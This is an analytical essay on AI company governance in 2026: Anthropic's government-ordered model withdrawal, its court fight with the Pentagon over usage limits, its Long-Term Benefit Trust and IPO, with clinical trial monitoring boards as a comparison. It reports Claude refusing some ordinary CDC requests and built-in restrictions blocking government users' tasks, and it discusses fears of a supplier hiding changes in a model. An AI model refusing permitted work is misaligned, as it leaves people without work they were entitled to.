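Partners put up with the withdrawal, but it disrupted them little because the models had been public for only three days. In Klein's terms, hardly anyone had yet acquired specific assets, such as software tuned to Fable 5 or staff trained on it. Most customers went back to what they had used the week before. Far more products would have failed if the government had ordered Anthropic to switch off Opus 4.8, or every Claude model at once, and the easy recovery in July is weak evidence of how those customers would have reacted.

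They also could not blame anyone at Anthropic for the decision. The company had fought the order, apologised and lobbied for the models' return, which put it on its customers' side. A safety committee that withdrew the same models on the same evidence would have had to defend its choice to customers, investors and probably Anthropic's own executives, who considered the danger minor. Accounts of that Friday describe Amodei and other executives arguing with officials, and none mentions a decision by the board. The episode therefore does not show whether anyone inside the company would stop a model already earning money.

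Switching to another American supplier offered little protection from similar disruption. Wingrove and Metz reported that within two weeks OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Customers abroad had more reason to look outside the United States. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours and the same thing to happen again six weeks later.

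Investors seem to have treated the order mostly as a risk of something worse. After the controls ended, the forecasting company FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's figures, not market prices. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders similar government action could recur and damage its standing with customers, partners and investors.

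The largest partners responded by trying to define the trigger. Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to work with Anthropic on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Under the first draft, a jailbreak would score higher if

- it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools do not;
- it works for many different kinds of attack;
- it takes little skill or effort to turn into a real attack;
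- other people can easily find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on at least the first of these. With an agreed score, both sides could have checked more on 12 June than whether the other was sincere. Anthropic proposed to begin countermeasures against the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The draft did not give a score at which the company would withdraw a model.

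## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a supplier's right to refuse

When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it was already fighting the company in court over the opposite concern, that Anthropic might stop a model the government wanted to keep running. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for two purposes, and the department responded by labelling the company a risk to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, led the negotiations, so the dispute was about company policy and not an order from a separate safety body such as its Long-Term Benefit Trust. But a customer that objects to a supplier's discretion has the same reasons to object if a safety body holds it.

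### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to handle top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

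Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce these contractual limits by technical means, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow them.

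In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

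On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. This made a compromise harder, because Anthropic would now have needed an exception to a general rule.

### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, despite the danger that label implies, he might treat Claude as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

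Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies blocked Claude the same day. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude, which suggests that it relied heavily on the model.

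The talks continued for a few more days, but the two sides never reached an agreement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic could afford to lose its own $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, but Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened its business with every company that also sells to the military. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut the company's estimate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

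### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

The government argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. In a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during fighting. He told the court in a declaration on 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation.

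Michael relied partly on two incidents. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its prohibitions. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. The record does not show what worried the executive, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

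Anthropic answered with sworn evidence about how it delivers its models. It hands a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the model before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic cannot see what users ask, change the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests. By contrast, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 through a public service and could withdraw it within hours.

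The government produced no evidence against this account and soon changed its argument. In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that Anthropic might instead hide changes in a future model. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, said it worried that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" instead of merely objecting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In a reply brief quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic argued that this retreat alone made the designation unlawful.

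### Two laws, two results

Hegseth had used two separate laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
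| Result | Lin blocked the designation in March 2026 and struck it down in August | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026 |

Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026), which the injunction allowed. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made the result permanent. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

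The Washington court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supply during an active conflict, according to MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports both remarks.

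Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion of 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The recent disagreement over a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (AP, 2026).

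The majority also found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Section 4713 lets an agency act first and give notice afterwards if national security urgently requires it. The government used this emergency power against a supplier it accused of being unpredictable. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

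Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its dealings with contractors outside military work. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably grant the request.

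### An announced limit or a sudden stop

The Pentagon had known about the two prohibitions for as long as it had used Claude, and could have planned around them by buying another model for those tasks. A shutdown in the middle of an operation would have allowed no such planning. For months the Pentagon objected to the announced limits. It first raised the fear of sudden or hidden interference in Michael's memorandum of 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation and while the two sides were still exchanging drafts. The announced limits therefore look like the real cause of the dispute, although officials may also have come to fear a shutdown.

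The government's best argument is that an announced limit can still produce a surprise. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" have unclear boundaries, and the two sides might discover only during an operation that they interpret the terms differently. Refusals that come from a model's training are also hard to predict, because testing may not reveal all of them and users may discover them only when they ask for something. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but soldiers under fire could not wait for a fix. The government can also argue that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out.

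If Michael described the December meeting accurately, Anthropic made this problem worse by offering to grant exceptions by phone. It probably meant to be flexible, but a commander can plan around a flat prohibition more easily than around a permission that depends on who answers the call.

Anthropic's best argument is that it acted as a predictable supplier should. It stated its limits in the contract, explained them and offered an orderly handover if the Pentagon could not accept them. A company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet. The government told Lin that the danger of hidden changes existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She concluded that accepting the terms would not have been enough for Anthropic to avoid the designation. If so, a promise of continuous service would not have reassured the Pentagon either.

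The Pentagon was entitled to insist on unrestricted use and to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed. Its case for designating the company a potential saboteur is much weaker, because it abandoned its main technical claim and kept negotiating after the designation. The Washington court nevertheless thought that Claude's built-in restrictions, its past refusals and the dispute over a military operation were enough to justify excluding it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the judges had relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

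### Terms for other suppliers

Hegseth's January directive applies to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon. Its phrase "any lawful use" governs what the customer may do with a model. A company could accept the phrase and still reserve the right to suspend service in an emergency, as suppliers do in their standard commercial terms, unless another clause removed that right. But a supplier that handed over a finished model, as Anthropic did, could not suspend service on its own.

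OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. He was criticising a competitor that had just benefited from Anthropic's exclusion. But some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic before the Washington court in their personal capacities.

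On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the ban on Anthropic into all current and future contracts with defence companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products that contained Claude. CCIA, a technology industry group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling had widened the meaning of a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of where they stood. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

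The ruling may also discourage suppliers from asking how the military uses their models. Michael's memorandum listed the executive's question about a military operation as one reason for the designation, and the Washington court cited the resulting uncertainty when it upheld the designation.

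## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its public offering

Anthropic has a safety body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it played no visible part in the company's two disputes with the US government in 2026, which executives handled. The trust chooses a majority of Anthropic's directors and leaves them and the managers they supervise to run the company. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. To sell its shares, it had to tell investors who controls it, which of its decisions might cost them money and how much it has promised to spend on computing.

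### The trustees

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on its design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so the trustees pursue an aim instead of looking after particular beneficiaries. The trust has the same aim as the company, to combine profit with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

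A trust without beneficiaries needs someone else to enforce the trustees' duties. The trust agreement gives that role to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trust is supposed to restrain these same parties, and Morley and colleagues mention no public official with a similar role. At OpenAI, by contrast, two state attorneys general oversee the safety committee's powers.

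The trust has five seats with one-year terms. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and they have since elected their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. When Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined, it said that trustees own no Anthropic shares and are paid only for their time. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other members in late October 2026 as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

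The fifth seat had been empty since August. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the seat's previous holder, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to antagonise its executives, even if the trustee owns no shares.

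None of the four remaining trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The criticism is fair, although Bernanke's experience of managing a financial crisis and Stubbs's work advising the US government on defence technology might help in an emergency. In September 2026, OpenAI's non-profit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee.

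Trustees without technical expertise depend heavily on what the company tells them. The trustees may request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic may refuse to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The exception for customer information could matter in a crisis, because evidence of misuse is often in customers' requests to the model.

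### A majority with an empty seat

The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of stock. At first this stock entitled the trustees to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised more money. Each large investment could therefore bring the trust closer to control of the board. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the board now has seven seats, and the trust can appoint and remove four of the directors.

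In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, apparently bringing the number of directors it had chosen to four. Another of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned the following month. His seat was still vacant on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), described the board. It then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

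The vacancy changed who would win a divided vote. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to withdraw a model and the other three had not, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have decided. The trust had a right to a majority all that summer, including the weeks when Fable 5 was offline, but had not filled the seat that would have given it one.

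### Whether the trustees can stop a model

The trustees can advise Anthropic and choose directors, but they cannot order it to withdraw a model or halt a training run. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company denied them authority over daily management or setting strategy in its filing for the share offering.

It is less clear who inside the company makes the final decision about releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to leave such decisions to the board. Directors can normally overrule the managers they supervise, but only if they know what the managers have decided.

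If the trustees came to believe that a model already in use was dangerous, and the executives disagreed, the trustees would have to act in stages:

1. They would gather evidence, probably by asking the company for it.
2. They would advise the executives and the board to withdraw the model.
3. If the executives refused, they would try to persuade the directors to order the withdrawal, which would take four votes on a full board.
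4. If the directors refused as well, they could remove the ones they had elected and appoint others.
5. The new directors would study the evidence and vote.

The directors could finish the third stage in a day if they already agreed with the trustees. Replacing them would probably take much longer, since the trust left one seat empty for more than four months in 2026. The trustees could appoint stand-ins overnight, but staff and investors would then get an order from newcomers who had hardly had time to read the evidence. The engineering is much faster. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within five hours of receiving the government's letter.

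Anthropic does not seem to have designed the trust for emergencies. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic wrote that it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit properly "at key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. A body that meets to choose directors suits decisions the company can foresee, such as whether to sell itself or build a new kind of model.

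The trustees' right to advance notice fits this purpose. Anthropic has to tell them before it takes certain major steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but it cannot help them with a model that turns out to be dangerous after release, because nobody can give advance notice of that.

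A board committee might act faster. In October, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The report does not describe the committee's powers, but if the board has authorized it to hold back or withdraw a model, two people could make a decision that would otherwise need four votes.

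Even directors chosen by the trust must weigh shareholders' interests, unlike OpenAI's directors when they decide questions of safety. But because they must also weigh the company's public purpose, the law partly protects a director who votes for a costly withdrawal. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that the directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other concerns.

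### Who votes on what

Anthropic's share classes separate ownership from control. The table draws on Lichtenberg and on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to offer its shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
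| N | Strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

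Commercial partners have gained very little formal control from their investments. Before the offering, holders of preferred shares elected one director. Reuters's description of an early copy of the filing, in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), suggests that the founders now control the vote for that seat. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

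The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1 per cent of the votes. If they cannot agree, their votes follow the split among Class A holders, and only then would public investors have real influence. The arrangement lasts until the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the board will divide into three sections whose members serve three-year terms, which makes it hard to replace the whole board at once. Partners who want stable leadership therefore get much of it from the founders' control, without any votes of their own. The trust is the main threat to that stability, because its four directors could dismiss a chief executive whom the founders supported.

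The trustees can be overruled, although the exact terms are hard to establish. Morley and colleagues explained that a change that materially weakened the trust would normally need the consent of both trustees and shareholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they and the directors could also agree to such a change without the shareholders. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority was to grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

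The lawyers gave no figure for the supermajority, and a few percentage points could matter a great deal. At 85 per cent, holders of slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes could save the trust, while at two-thirds it would take more than a third. loops looked for the rule in September's certificate of incorporation and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The mechanism is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

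The public offering seems to have changed who could overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can do so if the employees join them. Amazon and Google have no votes, so the structure protects the trustees much better from commercial partners than from people who work at Anthropic. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the staff had to threaten to resign before the directors gave way. Anthropic's staff might be able to overrule the trust by voting with the founders, and the value of their shares could affect how they vote. The founders have less to gain financially than their holdings suggest, since each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them.

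### The promise to pause

The trust's slowness would have mattered less if there had been a written rule for stopping. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more powerful models, came close to such a rule. According to the original text quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on the policy's history, its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outruns the necessary safeguards.

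As that essay points out, the pause followed from the logic of the system, but no sentence explicitly promised it. Some employees still took it as a firm commitment. One longtime critic says staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses knew his judgement would fail at the critical moment, so he arranged in advance for his crew to ignore his orders, and the comparison shows that these employees thought the policy was meant to bind the company in the same way.

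Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the October filing shows that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but regards slowing the development of the most advanced AI as useful only if the whole industry does it. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. The founders held a similar view in 2023, when their lawyers wrote that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

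This reasoning is strongest when the danger comes from the race between companies. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers might take its customers and influence, and the world would reach dangerous AI at about the same time. The reasoning is much weaker when the danger comes from one particular model. If a model is attacking other people's computers, its developer can stop the attack by shutting it down, whatever competitors do. OpenAI paused parts of its own training in the summer and autumn of 2026 for this kind of reason, without waiting for Anthropic or Google.

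Critics doubt that Anthropic will accept large losses for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz thought the company had used the filing to play down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for precautions, to sound like a normal company. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She also wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead American companies to rethink their safeguards.

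The change was not clearly an improvement for commercial partners. It made a long pause less likely but also harder to predict. A partner could have studied the old policy's safety levels and judged when a pause was coming, while any future pause will depend much more on what executives and directors think at the time. The trustees also lost a standard for judging the company. They could have asked whether Anthropic had met its own conditions for continuing, but now they have to argue that stopping would be wise.

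The trustees may have gained something in return. *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, reports that they can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, though a blog post is rather thin evidence. Such a review would give them facts that did not come only from the managers they oversee. It would not stop the model under review, so the trustees would still need directors willing to act on the findings.

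### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic gave new shareholders unusually direct warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) describes the length of the risk section, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the copy of the filing Reuters saw, Anthropic also cautioned that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, and lower the value of its shares.

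The company gave examples of revenue it had already given up. It had restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and had decided against developing image and video generators in order to use the computing power for research and safety. These decisions suggest that Anthropic will delay or forgo products before customers depend on them. They are weaker evidence that it would withdraw a model earning billions of dollars.

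Warnings of this kind work somewhat like a safety exception for shareholders. An investor who read them before buying shares would find it hard to complain that a costly safety decision was unforeseeable. But the warning about governance covers anything from a postponed feature to the shutdown of every Claude model, so it does not help an investor estimate how likely either is. It also does not help customers and suppliers, whose rights come from their own contracts.

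The offering succeeded despite the warnings. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The shares sold for $83 and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Investors were evidently willing to buy shares in a company whose directors they could not choose, at least while it was growing quickly and nobody had used the trust's powers against its executives.

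### The cost of idle computers

Anthropic's largest obligations are to the companies that supply its computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the October filing, and Mowshowitz put all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. In November, Fortune reported about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The figures probably differ because they cover different kinds of spending. The largest equals about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion.

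One contract suggests what a pause might cost. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor article written before the filing became public, cites a reported agreement for Anthropic to pay Elon Musk's company xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. If the payments continued while the machines were idle, a two-week pause would cost about $575 million, or $41 million a day. The same article lists a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's AWS and a reported chip lease of about $36 billion.

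The published totals do not show whether any supplier has agreed to excuse payment during a safety pause. A take-or-pay contract contains no such excuse unless the parties write one in, and force majeure is unlikely to cover a pause ordered by Anthropic's own board. If neither applied, the company would owe the full amount.

However, a company that halts a training run can often use the same computers to serve customers, and a pause might even relieve a shortage of computing capacity. Withdrawing a popular model is financially worse because revenue falls while the payments for computing continue. The contracts therefore put more pressure on directors to keep existing models running than to keep training new ones. This matters for safety because a model in public use can harm many people before anyone notices.

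Anthropic could survive a short interruption of either kind. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand in October, before it received the proceeds of the offering. A pause of many months would be harder to survive, because the company has made its commitments assuming that revenue will keep growing.

Some suppliers have also become owners and potential lenders. Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the conditional financing Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner. Anthropic received cash it doesn't have to repay instead of a loan it might not have been able to draw, which should make it less dependent on Google in a crisis.

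The remaining loans could still give suppliers influence that their shares do not. Like the investors in Hart's venture capital contracts, a lender can reserve rights that take effect when a company does badly, such as the right to refuse further money if revenue drops. If Anthropic's financing has such conditions, withdrawing a major model could cut off credit just when the company needed it, even if no partner objected to the withdrawal.

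### Which powers have survived

On paper, the trust kept its power to choose directors through the public offering, with no expiry date, and investors accepted this. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions even if the Class T share disappeared or passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. But the founders can overrule the trustees with employees' support, so the trust's power is less secure than its permanence suggests.

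The trustees have used the power to appoint directors. They do not appear to have removed or replaced one to stop a model, so nobody knows how founders, staff and partners would respond if they did. There may have been no emergency that required the trust to act. It is also possible that the trustees would not have recognised one in time, because they work through directors, with an empty seat on the board and limited technical expertise.

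Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its policy in February 2026, just over three months before it confidentially submitted its plans for a share offering. There is no evidence that a cloud provider, customer or investor demanded the change. Commercial pressure may still have played a part if Anthropic feared losing customers and money to rivals that had made no such promise.

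## Clinical trial monitoring boards

A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, is an independent group that sees a clinical trial's results while the trial is running and may recommend stopping it. The trial's sponsor, the company or public agency responsible for it, normally doesn't see those results until the end. By contrast, Anthropic's trustees, a newer kind of safety body, depend on the company for most of what they know about its models.

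*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), traces the idea of these committees to 1967. That year, outside advisers to the National Heart Institute argued that somebody had to watch a trial's accumulating results to protect patients, but that people closely involved in designing the trial could not be fully objective about them. Drug companies began to use the committees widely in the 1990s. The draft will eventually replace FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006).

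### What the committee knows and what it decides

The sponsor usually appoints the board's members, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease or people experienced in running trials, and at least one is a statistician. They and the sponsor agree on a written charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets out when the board will meet, what data it will see, who may attend and which recommendations it can make.

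Meetings have two parts. Representatives of the sponsor can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the figures attend the closed session, where they compare the patients on the new treatment with the control group. Figures that separate the groups are called unblinded, and the FDA treats them that way even if the groups are labeled only A and B.

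After the closed session, the committee can recommend continuing, changing, suspending or stopping the trial. The sponsor then makes the decision. The FDA's draft is explicit about this, and so is the ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025), an international standard that regulators and the drug industry wrote together.

The committee only advises the sponsor, which has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. But the committee has nearly all the information, and therefore much of the real authority. A sponsor that rejected a recommendation to stop would be overruling the only people who had studied the evidence, and it would later have to defend that choice to a regulator. OpenAI's safety committee is in the opposite position. It has the legal power to block releases, but nearly all its information comes from the company's managers.

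This arrangement works only if the members are independent. The FDA recommends that they have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving on the board, and no other role in the trial. It also advises against appointing anyone known to have strong views about the treatment. The ICH asks for relevant expertise, managed conflicts of interest, written procedures and documented decisions.

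The FDA acknowledges that a very strict definition of independence would exclude the researchers who know most about a disease, because they have usually worked with the companies that develop treatments for it. It prefers to let the committee hear from the sponsor's experts under fixed limits on what those experts may see and discuss. However, the sponsor chooses and pays the committee's members, and could pick people it expected to be cautious about stopping a trial.

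### A known rule and a secret result

Because a monitoring board works in secret, a decision to stop a trial surprises almost everyone. After most meetings, the board tells the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed. It sends the same message whether the drug looks harmless or one more death would lead to a serious warning. The sponsor therefore cannot prepare its investors or the hospitals in the trial for a stop.

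If doctors learned from interim results that one group was doing slightly better, they might stop enrolling patients or steer them towards the favoured treatment, and the trial could no longer give a reliable answer. Keeping the results secret also helps the sponsor. The FDA points out that a sponsor that has not seen the comparison can change the trial in response to outside news without being suspected of trying to improve a disappointing result.

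The rules for stopping are much less secret. The protocol and charter normally fix the schedule of interim analyses and the strength of evidence that would justify ending the trial early, and the sponsor has agreed to both. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main standard for reporting trials, recommends that researchers explain their interim analyses and stopping guidelines when they publish. The sponsor therefore knows roughly when bad news could arrive and what would count as bad news, so it can plan for the possibility without knowing whether bad news is coming.

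### Five looks at one trial

Each stopping boundary is a number that the committee compares with the trial's results. Statisticians usually express the difference between two groups as a *z*-score, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance). If the treatment has no effect, a single analysis at the end of a large trial will give a *z*-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 5 per cent of the time, a rate of false alarms that researchers generally accept.

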